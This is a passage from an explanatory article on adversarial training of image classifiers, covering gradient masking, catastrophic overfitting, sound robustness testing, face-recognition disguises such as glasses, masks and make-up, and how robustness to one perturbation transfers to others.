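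*Ensemble Adversarial Training* explains this failure using Kurakin and colleagues' own network. A network can reach a low loss under a one-step attack by becoming resistant to all small changes, as the engineer intends. It can also do so through gradient masking, in which its loss becomes so sharply curved around each picture that the slope at the picture no longer points towards harmful changes. The attack follows the slope and produces a picture that is easy to classify, so the training loss falls even though harmful changes still exist close by.

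To check for it, Tramèr and colleagues compared a one-step attack with a many-step attack on 1,000 pictures. The one-step attack reached 19% of the many-step attack's loss on an ordinary network, but only 7% on the retrained network. The retrained network's slopes were steeper on average than the ordinary network's, but less useful to an attacker.

The table gives ImageNet error rates for changes of up to 16, so lower is better for the defender. Both networks have the same architecture.

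| Attack | Ordinary network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step, as used in training | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Most harmful attack computed on other networks | 51.2% | 40.8% |
| Two steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| A random step, then one step along the slope | 80.0% | 64.8% |

On the training attack, the retrained network looks almost fully repaired. But attacks computed on other networks, without access to its weights, do more harm than the white-box attack. A good white-box attack should do at least as much harm as these, since it uses the network's weights. The attack in the last row does even more harm. It takes a random step out of the sharply curved area, then a single step along the slope at the new point, which brings the error rate to 64.8%. Two steps along the slope do less harm, so a random first step worked better than one that followed the network's own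 slope.

Tramèr and colleagues also added the random step to the training attack, this time on handwritten digits. The network got over 90% of digits right under that attack but 18.0% under 20-step PGD. The network had adapted to the improved attack in much the same way.

Attacks generated on other, fixed networks avoid this problem, because the network being trained cannot weaken them. On ImageNet, adding such attacks to the training reduced the worst error under transferred attacks from 40.8% to about 33%. White-box attacks with a random start or several steps remained about as harmful as before.

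Gradient masking was common in other defences too. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference that were meant to resist white-box attacks. Seven relied on a form of gradient masking, and the researchers developed attacks to get round it.

### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training sometimes works well for a while and then fails within one or two passes through the training data. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named this catastrophic overfitting. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with pixel changes of up to 8 and tested them with a strong version of PGD that took 50 steps from each of 10 random starting points.

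| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8 from the original picture | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| One step of 8 from a random point | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10 from a random point | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16 from a random point | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven smaller steps (PGD) | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Training with the one-step method took about 12 minutes, compared with 69 for PGD, but a poor choice of starting point or step length left the network with no resistance to attack, and this failure does not show up in clean accuracy.

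Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) recorded the collapse during training in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. Around the 23rd pass through the data, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. An engineer testing only with FGSM would have seen an improvement and missed the collapse.

They also compared the slopes at each picture with the slopes at a random point nearby. Their measure is 1 if the two sets point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass. Because the slopes now differed so much between nearby points, FGSM could no longer find harmful changes. This looks like gradient masking that sets in abruptly.

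The two groups disagree about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues thought it exposed the network to more varied attacks, which kept the network from learning to resist only FGSM's full-distance changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD but forcing every pixel change to the maximum. The network reached 50.64% accuracy under attack, versus 50.48% with ordinary PGD training, so variety was apparently not essential.

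Their own explanation is that a random start makes the total change shorter on average, and a slope is a better guide over a short distance. To support this, they removed the randomness and reduced the FGSM step from 8 to 7, which gave 45.35% accuracy, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. The random start stopped working when they allowed larger changes, and accuracy under PGD was again 0% at a limit of 10.

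Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network with one layer of four filters, small enough that they could see what had changed. One filter had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplified fine noise. When they set it to zero, the agreement between nearby slopes rose from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not trace the collapse to a single filter in deep networks.

Catastrophic overfitting also occurs with attacks other than FGSM. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) shows it with another one-step attack and describes it as overfitting to whichever weak attack the training uses. Andriushchenko and Flammarion even saw it with two-step PGD when the permitted change was large enough. On ImageNet, however, plain FGSM training did not collapse when the permitted change was limited to 2 or 4.

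The collapse is at least easy to detect. Wong and colleagues recommend running a 5-step PGD attack on one batch of pictures after each pass through the data, and stopping if accuracy suddenly drops. Stopping early kept some resistance in their first failed network (38.86% accuracy under PGD), but clean accuracy was only 71.14%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion instead penalise differences between nearby slopes, which prevented the collapse in their tests but made training about three times slower than with plain FGSM. Researchers have since proposed many other remedies, such as learned starting points. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) reviews several and concludes that they still don't adequately explain the mechanism.

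### Training on strong attacks

Networks trained on strong, recomputed attacks have done much better under later testing than the networks with catastrophic overfitting, which lost all their accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier got 93.2% of digits right under a fresh version of its 40-step training attack, and 89.3% under their strongest attack. On CIFAR-10, increasing the attack from 7 to 20 steps lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%, and accuracy was 46.8% under an attack with a different loss function. In both cases, a much stronger attack lowered accuracy by about four points.

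Andriushchenko and Flammarion wrote in 2020 that nobody had broken the larger PGD-trained models in public challenges. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, also counted adversarial training among the few defences that no one had defeated. Their new tests lowered the robust accuracy of 13 published models by more than 10% and showed that some other defences did not work at all.

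The evidence is even stronger for small networks. Wong and colleagues trained two kinds of digit classifier, one with PGD and one with randomly started FGSM, and tested them with an exact method that covers every permitted change. It proved that the PGD-trained classifier was right on 96.7% of test digits under any change of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same classifier had scored 97.66% against their PGD attack, so PGD had missed successful attacks on at most about one digit in a hundred. The FGSM-trained classifier did equally well (96.8% proved), so an attack that needs less computation can be good enough for training if it doesn't trigger a collapse. The exact method was too slow for larger changes or for datasets more complex than handwritten digits.

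Training on a strong attack does not guarantee success, though. Kurakin and colleagues trained on many-step attacks on ImageNet in 2016 and gained no resistance from it. They thought much larger networks might be necessary. "Undefeated" here means that better attacks did not lower the measured accuracy by much, but the CIFAR-10 network still misclassified more than half of the attacked photographs.

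### What a sound test includes

The failures above suggest that a test of a repaired classifier must use a fresh attack that takes the whole defence into account, as Sharif and colleagues' attack did when they added the detector. The attack should take many steps from several starting points, and the tester should check that more steps would no longer raise the loss. The test should also include attacks that do not follow the network's gradients, because gradient masking can defeat attacks that do, however many are tried.

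Croce and Hein combined much of this into a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step length and use different loss functions. The third searches for the smallest change that alters the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that work, so it needs only the network's outputs. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still uses AutoAttack and describes it as a popular benchmark, because it is varied, has fixed settings and automatically checks whether its attacks have converged.

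When a classifier is tested against several attacks, the most informative figure is worst-of-several accuracy, the share of test pictures it still labels correctly under every attack. An average can hide a serious weakness. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the winning defence in a 2017 competition scored 95.3% on average over all the submitted attacks, but as little as 11.8% on some of them.

As a shortcut, testers sometimes look for the usual symptoms of gradient masking, such as transferred attacks doing better than white-box ones. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that a defence can pass the five standard checks and still depend on masking. This matters especially for defences that add random noise inside the network.

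Testing with even a good set of attacks can overestimate a defence's robustness. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, used a program to choose combinations of attacks and tried them on 45 of the highest-ranked defences on a public leaderboard. For 29 of them, the new combinations gave a stronger test than the best previously known.

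## From glasses to hats, lipstick and masks: tests on face recognition

An attacker whose glasses no longer fool a face recogniser can try another disguise. Researchers have fooled these systems with hat stickers, make-up, fabric masks and forehead patches. Two studies have tested whether retraining a network on one kind of alteration protects it against disguises that were not in its training data.

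The networks in the glasses experiments chose a name from a fixed list of 10 or 143 people. Researchers tested most of the newer disguises on systems that use a network such as ArcFace or FaceNet to turn each photograph into an embedding, a long list of numbers that describes the face. The system compares this embedding with the stored embeddings of known people, usually by cosine similarity, which reaches its maximum of 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. It accepts the best match if the similarity is above a threshold and otherwise treats the person as unknown. An operator can add someone by storing a photograph, without retraining the network. To dodge recognition, a wearer has to bring the similarity to their own stored photograph below the threshold.

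### The other disguises

In *AdvHat*, Komkov and Petiushko (2019) put a printed rectangular sticker on the front of a hat and tested it against ArcFace on ten people aged 5 to 36. They reported similarity scores instead of a success rate, because success depends on the threshold, which for ArcFace ranges from 0.328 to 0.823 depending on how many false matches the operator will accept. The sticker usually lowered the similarity by more than 0.5. Only one of the ten wearers still scored above 0.2, so at least nine would have gone unrecognised even at the lowest threshold. The sticker had the least effect on two children under ten, whose similarity was lower to begin with. It still worked when four of the wearers tilted their heads or the lighting changed, but it had a weaker effect on other networks.

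*Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) used ordinary cosmetics in everyday colours, partly because a guard can ask someone to take off a hat or glasses. The researchers used FaceNet to work out the make-up for each of 20 volunteers, and a make-up artist applied it. The volunteers walked down a corridor past two cameras connected to ArcFace. Although the attack was black-box, ArcFace recognised them in only 1.22% of the frames in which it detected a face.

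In *Adv-Makeup*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2021) generated eye shadow for impersonation and tested it digitally on four networks. They treated each network in turn as the unknown target and used the other three to compute the attack. On 1,000 pairs of faces from a standard collection of web photographs, the eye shadow succeeded 6% to 22% of the time, compared with 3% to 20% for a hat sticker and 3% to 12% for glasses. On a set of higher-quality portraits, it succeeded 23% to 64% of the time. In physical trials with 20 people, the eye shadow also did better than hats and glasses against two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's.

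The most effective disguise in a realistic setting may be the fabric mask that Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021) tested during the pandemic in *Adversarial Mask*. Every wearer had the same printed pattern. Thirty people walked along a corridor under a security camera, and the system reported a person only if ArcFace recognised them in at least seven of ten consecutive frames. The mask hid 29 of the 30. None of the comparison masks, which included a plain blue one and two printed with the lower half of a face, hid more than five.

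Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, made a grey forehead patch using only the similarity scores that ArcFace returned. Ten people wore it while walking towards a camera. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of frames, depending on the lighting and the set of other faces, and FaceNet did so in 92% to 99%. However, FaceNet may be easy to fool. In digital tests, a strip of somebody else's forehead defeated it in 68.2% of cases, but defeated ArcFace in only 5.7%.

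The table compares three of these disguises with an undisguised face and with an ordinary version of the same disguise, such as random make-up or a plain blue mask. Each figure is the share of frames or photographs in which the system recognised the wearer. The face-paint figures, from tests by Borsukiewicz and colleagues this year, are averages over ten networks.

| Disguise | Study | People | Plain face | Ordinary version | Computed version |
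|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make-up | Guetta and colleagues | 20 | 47.57% | 33.73% | 1.22% |
| Fabric mask | Zolfi and colleagues | 30 | 74.83% | 53.04% | 5.72% |
| Face paint | Borsukiewicz and colleagues | 20 | 99.5% | 94.9% | 80.2% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the first two come from video of people walking, where even a plain face often goes unrecognised in a single frame, while the third comes from high-quality photographs in steady light. The ordinary versions show how much of the effect comes from covering or colouring the face at all, which for the mask is about 22 of the 69 percentage points.

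Accuracy with face paint also varied widely between networks. Two versions of FaceNet fell to 48.7% and 55.3%, while five of the ten networks stayed above 90%. When an image generator added the same pattern to photographs, average accuracy was only 26.2%. This gap matters for the retraining experiments below, which all used digital disguises.

### Training on faint noise and testing on glasses

Most adversarial training adds faint noise to the whole picture. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested whether this also protects against disguises. They built a recogniser for ten celebrities from the same VGG feature-extracting layers that Sharif and colleagues had used, and it correctly identified 98.94% of test photographs. They retrained it with PGD noise of various strengths, then ran the 2016 glasses attack against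 each version, with the same frame shape and up to 300 steps.

The best results came from training with changes of up to 8 on the 255-point brightness scale. Strong glasses attacks still brought accuracy below 40%, and clean accuracy was below 70%. Using 50 PGD steps in training instead of 7 made almost no difference. Wu and colleagues also tried raising the limit on changes in stages from 4 to 32, which kept clean accuracy higher but gave much less protection against the glasses.

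A different defence, randomised smoothing, did even worse. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture (1,000 in these tests), classifies each one, and takes the most common answer. Its accuracy was below 20% even against fairly weak glasses attacks, and often close to zero against strong ones.

Wu and colleagues checked whether the training had failed by attacking the networks with fresh noise. Under a 20-step noise attack of size 8, the network trained in stages up to a limit of 16 got 73.62% of photographs right, while the untreated network got 0%. The training had worked against noise, so they concluded that the problem was the mismatch between noise and glasses.

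Another test used a square patch, computed to make the network identify any face as one chosen person and placed at a random position and angle. Noise training lowered accuracy on this test. When the patch covered 5% of the picture, the untreated network was right 80.69% of the time, while the eight noise-trained versions were right between 21.80% and 57.38% of the time. Some of these versions also did poorly on clean photographs, but that doesn't fully explain the drop, because one version got 97.89% of clean photographs right and only 52.49% of patched ones.

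Training against one attack made another more effective, at least for small patches on faces. With patches covering 20% or more of the picture, all eight versions did better than the untreated network, although none got more than 29% right. On traffic signs, which Wu and colleagues also tested, noise training usually helped against small patches too. The harm therefore depends on the images and the size of the patch.

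### Training on adversarial rectangles

Glasses, stickers and patches all cover a small, connected part of the picture with a strong pattern. Wu and colleagues therefore trained on a simple stand-in for all of them, a rectangle of fixed size that the attacker can place anywhere and fill with almost any pattern. On faces it measured 100 by 50 or 70 by 70 pixels, about 10% of the picture. For each training photograph, the program does the following:

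1. It slides a plain grey rectangle across the photograph, five pixels at a time, and calculates the loss at each position.
2. It keeps the position where the loss is highest.
3. It runs 30 or 50 steps of PGD inside the rectangle, where each colour value can move by up to half the brightness scale.
4. It gives the result the correct name and updates the network's weights.

Searching with a grey rectangle greatly reduces the computation. A rectangle of 100 by 50 pixels fits into the picture at 875 of these positions, so a 50-step attack at every one would take 43,750 steps per photograph. The grey search needs 875 loss calculations, which take less computation than attack steps, and then 50 attack steps at one position. However, the best position for a grey rectangle may not be the best one for a patterned rectangle.

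A faster version of the search computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel once, finds the 30 positions where the squared gradients inside the rectangle have the largest sum, and tries the grey rectangle only there. Networks trained this way were slightly less resistant to glasses than those trained with the full search.

The rectangle-trained networks did far better against glasses than the noise-trained ones. In *FACESEC*, a later study with two of the same researchers, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021) put the improvement in robustness at 80%. The rectangle's exact shape mattered little as long as training used enough PGD steps. The result against glasses is good evidence that the training protects against an unseen disguise, since no rectangle has the outline of glasses frames.

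The next table gives accuracy under the other two attacks. The noise-trained network is the one trained in stages up to a limit of 16. The stop-sign attack, which Eykholt and colleagues devised in 2018, adds stickers to a stop sign that make a network classify it as a different sign.

| Test | Untreated | Trained on noise | Trained on rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, no attack | 99.30% | 94.15% | 99.30% |
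| Faces, patch covering 5% | 80.69% | 48.26% | 98.72% |
| Faces, patch covering 10% | 41.21% | 34.38% | 97.83% |
| Faces, patch covering 20% | 9.76% | 23.54% | 81.24% |
| Faces, patch covering 25% | 5.75% | 19.02% | 24.19% |
| Stop signs, no attack | 100% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Stop signs, stickers (1,000 steps) | 25% | 42.5% | 90.5% |

On faces, training with a rectangle that covers 10% of the picture also protects against much larger patches, but most of this protection disappears as the patch grows from 20% to 25% of the picture. An attacker who knows this could use a bigger patch, though it would be more conspicuous.

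The stop-sign result shows less generalization to a new kind of attack than the glasses result, because the test stickers were a set of small rectangles and so resembled the training attack. The test also used only 40 signs, so each sign accounts for 2.5 percentage points of accuracy. On ordinary pictures of all 16 kinds of traffic sign in the data, retraining lowered accuracy from 98.69% to 92.51%. With the faster search, accuracy on those pictures was 95.82%, and accuracy under the strongest sticker attack was 84%.

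Wu and colleagues tried other shapes, including a large triangle, a heart covering 8% of the face, and a combination of triangles and a circle. Rectangle training also improved resistance to these, on both faces and traffic signs.

Training on rectangles did not make the face recogniser resistant to faint noise. With changes of up to 2 on the brightness scale, the original network got 44.04% of photographs right, and the rectangle-trained versions got between 33.40% and 40.64%. With changes of up to 8, every version scored zero. Wu and colleagues call rectangle training "largely unhelpful" against noise, because it is designed for attacks that leave most of the picture unchanged. That is fair for faces, but in their traffic-sign tests, rectangle training raised accuracy under noise of size 8 from 24.65% to between 39.02% and 46.86%.

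In these tests, Wu and colleagues added every pattern to the digital picture rather than printing or wearing it. They regard the results as a lower limit on robustness to physical attacks, which are harder to carry out. The large gap between simulated and real face paint supports this view, though a stronger digital attack might still lower the figures.

### The same repair on five networks

Wu and colleagues had tested the rectangle training on one face network. Tong and colleagues applied it to five: VGGFace, FaceNet and three versions of ArcFace, with 18, 50 and 101 layers. Each network learned to recognise the same 100 people from 150 photographs per person. The test set had one photograph of each person, so each percentage point in the results represents one face.

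They then ran white-box dodging attacks with three disguises, again digitally:

- Glasses, as in the 2016 attack.
- Stickers on the forehead and both cheeks, covering about 20% of the picture.
- A face mask with a coarse grid of 16 by 8 coloured blocks, since cloth cannot hold a finely printed pattern.

Before retraining, each disguise fooled every network at least 94% of the time. After retraining, mask attacks still succeeded more than 70% of the time on four of the five networks, but on FaceNet their success rate fell from 100% to 24%. Glasses and stickers were considerably more effective than masks against the retrained FaceNet. The retrained VGGFace, by contrast, kept more than 70% accuracy under glasses and sticker attacks but was very vulnerable to masks.

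If Tong and colleagues had tested only VGGFace with glasses and stickers, they would have concluded that rectangle training protects against facial disguises in general. If they had tested only FaceNet with masks, they would have reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. An operator therefore can't assume that protection found on one network will hold on another, even with the same training attack.

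The size of the disguise doesn't fully explain these results, since VGGFace was fairly robust to stickers that covered about twice the area of the training rectangle. The number of choices open to the attacker doesn't fully explain them either, because the mask has only 128 blocks to colour, while the glasses can have a different colour at every pixel. The mask's position may matter, since it covers the mouth and much of the nose, but the experiment didn't separate the effect of position from the effects of size and coarse pattern.

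The mask was probably the stronger attack from the start. The white-box tests on the untreated networks don't show this, because nearly every attack succeeded. The difference became clear when Tong and colleagues restricted the attacker, either by withholding both the network and its training data or by requiring one pattern to work on a batch of 20 photographs. The table gives the range of success rates over the five untreated networks.

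| Attack on untreated networks | Glasses | Stickers | Masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker knows the network and its training data | 98–100% | 94–100% | 99–100% |
| Attacker knows neither | 3–23% | 0–5% | 26–30% |
| One pattern for 20 photographs | 2–62% | 0–61% | 56–91% |

Rectangle training may therefore fail against masks partly because the mask attack is strong, as well as because masks differ from rectangles. This makes FaceNet's result more surprising. FaceNet was the easiest network to fool with a shared mask pattern, at 91%, yet rectangle training protected it against masks better than it protected the other networks.

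The experiment has two further limits. Wu and colleagues had developed the rectangle training on VGGFace, so another size of rectangle or a longer training run might suit ArcFace better. Also, all five retrained networks chose from a fixed list of 100 people. Tong and colleagues also attacked systems that compare embeddings, without retraining them, and generally found these easier to fool than fixed-list networks when the attacker had no inside knowledge. For example, glasses fooled VGGFace in 79% of attempts when it compared embeddings, and in 23% when it chose from the list. The hat, make-up and fabric-mask attacks all targeted systems that compare embeddings, so results from fixed-list networks may overstate how well retraining would work against them.

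The two studies support training on a broad attack rather than on faint noise to stop disguises. Training on a rectangle that can appear anywhere protects against some disguises that the network has never seen. These disguises differ between networks, so an operator has to test each disguise on the system they use.

### The missing test

No published study appears to have trained a face recogniser on adversarial glasses alone and then attacked it with hats or make-up, so there is no direct evidence of how such training affects attacks with these other disguises. In 2019, Sharif and colleagues trained on ordinary glasses designs and tested only glasses. Wu and colleagues trained on rectangles and noise, and Tong and colleagues on rectangles.

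Some work on detecting disguises comes closer. *A Random-patch based Defense Strategy Against Physical Attacks for Face Recognition Systems* (2023) trains a detector on patches made of random triangles, rectangles and circles. The detector missed none of the hat or glasses attacks computed against ArcFace, the model used to generate its training attacks, but missed 16.16% of the hat attacks computed against a different network, MobileFaceNet. *RADAP* (2023) uses a separate network to locate the patch, and reports 91.39% accuracy against glasses shapes that were not in its training data, over 60 percentage points better than a rival defence. Both results suggest that training on varied shapes helps with new ones. But detecting a disguise is a different task from recognising the face behind it, and neither defence was trained on glasses alone.

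Zolfi and colleagues proposed adversarial training on masks but tested a different countermeasure, in which software pastes a plain blue mask over the patterned one before recognition. On video of people wearing the adversarial mask, this raised the share of frames with a correct match from 5.72% to 57.3%, slightly above the share for people wearing a real blue mask. The test used masks that had already been printed, so it covered only stored attacks. The countermeasure would also do nothing against a hat or make-up.

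Results from training on rectangles are a poor guide to the effects of training on glasses. The rectangles can land on the forehead, mouth or eyes, so the network has to learn to recognise faces with any of these covered. Glasses always cover the same area. The network could learn to ignore the area around the eyes and rely more on the forehead, cheeks and mouth, which would defend well against glasses but might make attacks with a hat sticker or a mask more effective. It could also learn to discount any bright pattern that looks computer-generated, which would help against stickers and masks but probably not against make-up in ordinary colours. Both are conjectures, and the nearest experiments had mixed results. Training on rectangles protected against glasses, while training on noise made small patches on faces more effective.

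## What training on one perturbation does to resistance against others

Outside face recognition, researchers have run similar tests on digits, photographs and malware, training a model on one attack and then testing it against another.

Training on one perturbation can raise a model's resistance to a second, leave it about the same, or lower it, compared with a model that has had only ordinary training. A tester therefore needs to score both models on the second attack. For example, if a retrained classifier gets only 9% of rotated pictures right and the ordinarily trained one gets 6%, retraining has not lowered resistance to rotation, even though 9% is a poor score.

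If an attack already fools the untreated model every time, a test with that attack can reveal only a benefit from retraining, because the result can't get any worse.

### Noise and rotations on small pictures

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, used the CIFAR-10 photographs to train a separate classifier on each of three attacks. The ℓ∞ attack could change each colour value by up to 4 on the 255-point scale. The ℓ1 attack could make changes totalling up to 2,000 on that scale, divided in any way among the picture's 3,072 colour values. The third attack rotated the picture by up to 30 degrees and shifted it by up to 3 pixels. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 test pictures.

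| Model | No attack | ℓ∞ noise | ℓ1 noise | Rotations and shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.9% |
| Trained on ℓ∞ noise | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 8.9% |
| Trained on ℓ1 noise | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | not reported |
| Trained on rotations and shifts | 94.9% | 0.0% | not reported | 82.5% |

Training on ℓ1 noise gave about three quarters as much protection against ℓ∞ noise as training on ℓ∞ noise itself, but training on ℓ∞ noise gave only a quarter of the protection against ℓ1 noise that direct training did. Little protection transferred between noise and rotations. The ℓ∞-trained model classified 8.9% of rotated and shifted pictures correctly, only three percentage points more than the model without adversarial training, and training on rotations gave no protection against ℓ∞ noise.

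How much training on one attack protects against another can depend on the dataset. On handwritten digits, training on ℓ1 noise left accuracy under ℓ∞ noise at 0.0%, the same as without adversarial training. This may be partly because the ℓ∞ attack was larger relative to the ℓ1 limit on digits than on CIFAR-10. An ℓ∞ attack that changes every value by the maximum allowed makes a total change about 6 times the ℓ1 limit on CIFAR-10, but more than 20 times the limit on digits, where each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

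Training a digit classifier on ℓ1 noise raised its accuracy under ℓ2 noise from 8.5% to 50.6%. Training on ℓ2 noise raised accuracy under ℓ1 noise from 12.4% to 68.0%. Training on ℓ∞ noise had almost no effect on either, with accuracy at 12.1% under ℓ1 noise and 11.3% under ℓ2 noise.

Testing only with PGD would have suggested a large benefit in this last case. The ℓ∞-trained digit classifier resists ℓ1 and ℓ2 PGD attacks well but fails against attacks that use only its outputs. Like Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier, it ignores pixels below a certain brightness, so PGD has no gradient to follow there. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels and push them past the threshold, but must find those pixels without the gradient. This is another case of gradient masking, which makes the model look resistant to attacks it was never trained on.

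### When noise training makes shifts more effective

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested ℓ∞-trained classifiers with the same limits on rotations and shifts. A rotation and a shift involve only three numbers (an angle and two distances), so they could try a grid of 775 combinations on each picture. They also tried two weaker attacks, one that took the worst of ten random combinations and one that followed the gradient of the loss for 200 steps.

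| Attack | Digits, untreated | Digits, ℓ∞-trained | CIFAR-10, untreated | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.31% | 98.65% | 92.62% | 80.21% |
| Following the slope | 79.84% | 81.23% | 62.69% | 33.24% |
| Worst of ten random tries | 73.32% | 51.18% | 20.13% | 19.38% |
| Full grid | 26.02% | 1.20% | 2.80% | 6.02% |

On digits, a full grid search over rotations and translations shows clear harm from the training, with accuracy falling from 26.02% to 1.20%. On CIFAR-10, it shows a small gain. Using only the gradient-based attack would have reversed both findings, suggesting a slight benefit on digits and serious harm on CIFAR-10. This attack often gets stuck because the loss has many small peaks and flat regions as the image rotates and shifts.

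The harm on digits came from the shifts. ℓ∞ training lowered accuracy on digits that were only shifted from 89.80% to 34.13%, but barely changed accuracy on digits that were only rotated (70.98% before and 72.03% after).

On CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ training lowered accuracy under shifts alone by about seven points and under rotations alone by about four. But the trained model also made more mistakes on unaltered images. Of the unaltered images each model classified correctly, the model without ℓ∞ training still got 71% right after shifts, and the trained model got 74% right. For rotations, the figures were 27% and 26%. The drop therefore came from a general loss of accuracy, and the trained model was no easier to fool by shifting or rotating images.

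Engstrom and colleagues call resistance to noise and resistance to rotations and shifts largely "orthogonal", meaning that one has little effect on the other. That fits their CIFAR-10 results, but not the drop on digits. Tramèr and Boneh tested the same two kinds of resistance on digits with a different network and found no harm, but their network already scored 0.0% under rotations and shifts without adversarial training, so its score could not have fallen.

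### Thirty-two attacks on larger photographs

These studies used small pictures and usually tested each attack at only one strength. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, used full-size photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and five perturbation types, each at six or seven strengths, for a total of 32 attacks. Three of the types were ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 noise. The fourth, elastic deformation, moves pixels smoothly, as if the picture were printed on rubber and stretched. The fifth, the JPEG attack, changes the numbers that the JPEG format uses to store a picture, with a limit on the largest change. They trained a model on each type at each strength and ran every attack against it.

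Training on elastic deformations caused the clearest harm. When the deformations were strong, it generally raised accuracy under strong deformations but lowered it under all the other attacks. The deformation attack is hard to optimise, and the researchers were not confident that it found the worst cases even with 100 steps, so the trained models may be less resistant to deformation than they seem.

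Training on ℓ2 noise gave slightly lower accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks than the more common training on ℓ∞ noise, but higher accuracy under every other type of attack. An engineer who doesn't know which attack to expect might therefore do better with ℓ2 noise, although the advantage was modest.

Kang and colleagues tested many attack strengths because results from a single strength can mislead. Stretching and noise have no natural common scale, so a model tested against weak noise and strong stretching will seem to resist noise better, whatever its training. To show this, they deliberately chose an unfair subset of their results, in which the ℓ1 and elastic attacks looked stronger than in the full set.

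They suggest that at the weakest attack strength tested, a model trained on the attack should be about as accurate on normal pictures as one trained without it. At the strongest, the attack should either greatly reduce a trained model's accuracy or alter pictures enough to confuse people. Even then, they draw only conclusions that hold across a range of strengths. The harm from elastic training does hold across a range, but a test at one strength could have missed it.

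### Fog, contrast and blur

Fog, poor contrast and camera noise can fool a classifier without an attacker, though an adversary can also exploit such changes by waiting for bad weather or picking a blurry photograph. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues compared a normally trained CIFAR-10 model with an adversarially trained one on 15 of these changes, each at five levels of severity, in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019). The table shows the average accuracy for some of them.

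| Change to the picture | Untreated | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% |
| Shot noise (grain, as in dim light) | 67.7% | 82.8% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 85.3% |
| Snow | 85.1% | 82.6% |
| Low contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% |

Adversarial training helped a great deal with noise and with some kinds of blur, but made the model clearly worse in fog. Whether it helped overall depends on how the results are averaged. Mean accuracy over the 15 image changes rose from 77.3% to 81.0%. Another common measure divides each error rate by that of the model without adversarial training on the same change, then averages the ratios. On this measure, the adversarially trained model was 8% worse. The second measure gives more weight to changes under which the other model classified images accurately, such as brightening, where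 the error rate more than doubled from 5% to 13%.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy much more in severe conditions. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, found that it lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points in the lightest fog, roughly as much as on clear pictures. It lowered accuracy from 76.58% to 44.17% in the heaviest fog and from 85.66% to 55.29% at the lowest contrast.

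The measured loss from adversarial training also depends on the untreated model used for comparison. In both studies, the adversarially trained model averaged 77.0% accuracy at low contrast, but the untreated model scored about 92% in Ford and colleagues' tests and 82% in Yin and colleagues'. The loss was therefore about 15 points in the first study and 5 in the second.

Ford and colleagues also tested the ℓ∞-trained digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues released. Pepper noise, which blackens random pixels, reduced its accuracy to 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for a network trained without adversarial examples. Ordinary random noise reduced its accuracy to 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the other network. The adversarially trained classifier did slightly better on digits with random smooth distortions (93.2% against 89.5%). Adversarial training had made this classifier worse at handling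 random noise, the opposite of the result on CIFAR-10.

Yin and colleagues looked for a pattern in the gains and losses by separating each picture into frequencies. Low frequencies are gradual changes in brightness across the picture, while high frequencies are fine detail. Fog and low contrast mainly affect low frequencies, and noise affects high ones much more. When the researchers added noise at only the very lowest frequencies, the model without adversarial training made fewer than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one. When they added the same amount of noise at high frequencies, the adversarially trained model did far better.

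This pattern is useful for guessing where a trained model may be weak, but not for choosing what to train on. Yin and colleagues trained a model on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog. The model became more resistant to low-frequency noise but less accurate in fog. In the heaviest fog it classified 46.3% of images correctly, compared with 74.3% for a model trained without the noise. Training on a perturbation that closely resembles a real one by a reasonable measure can still make a model worse at handling the real one.

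### A map of helpful and harmful pairs

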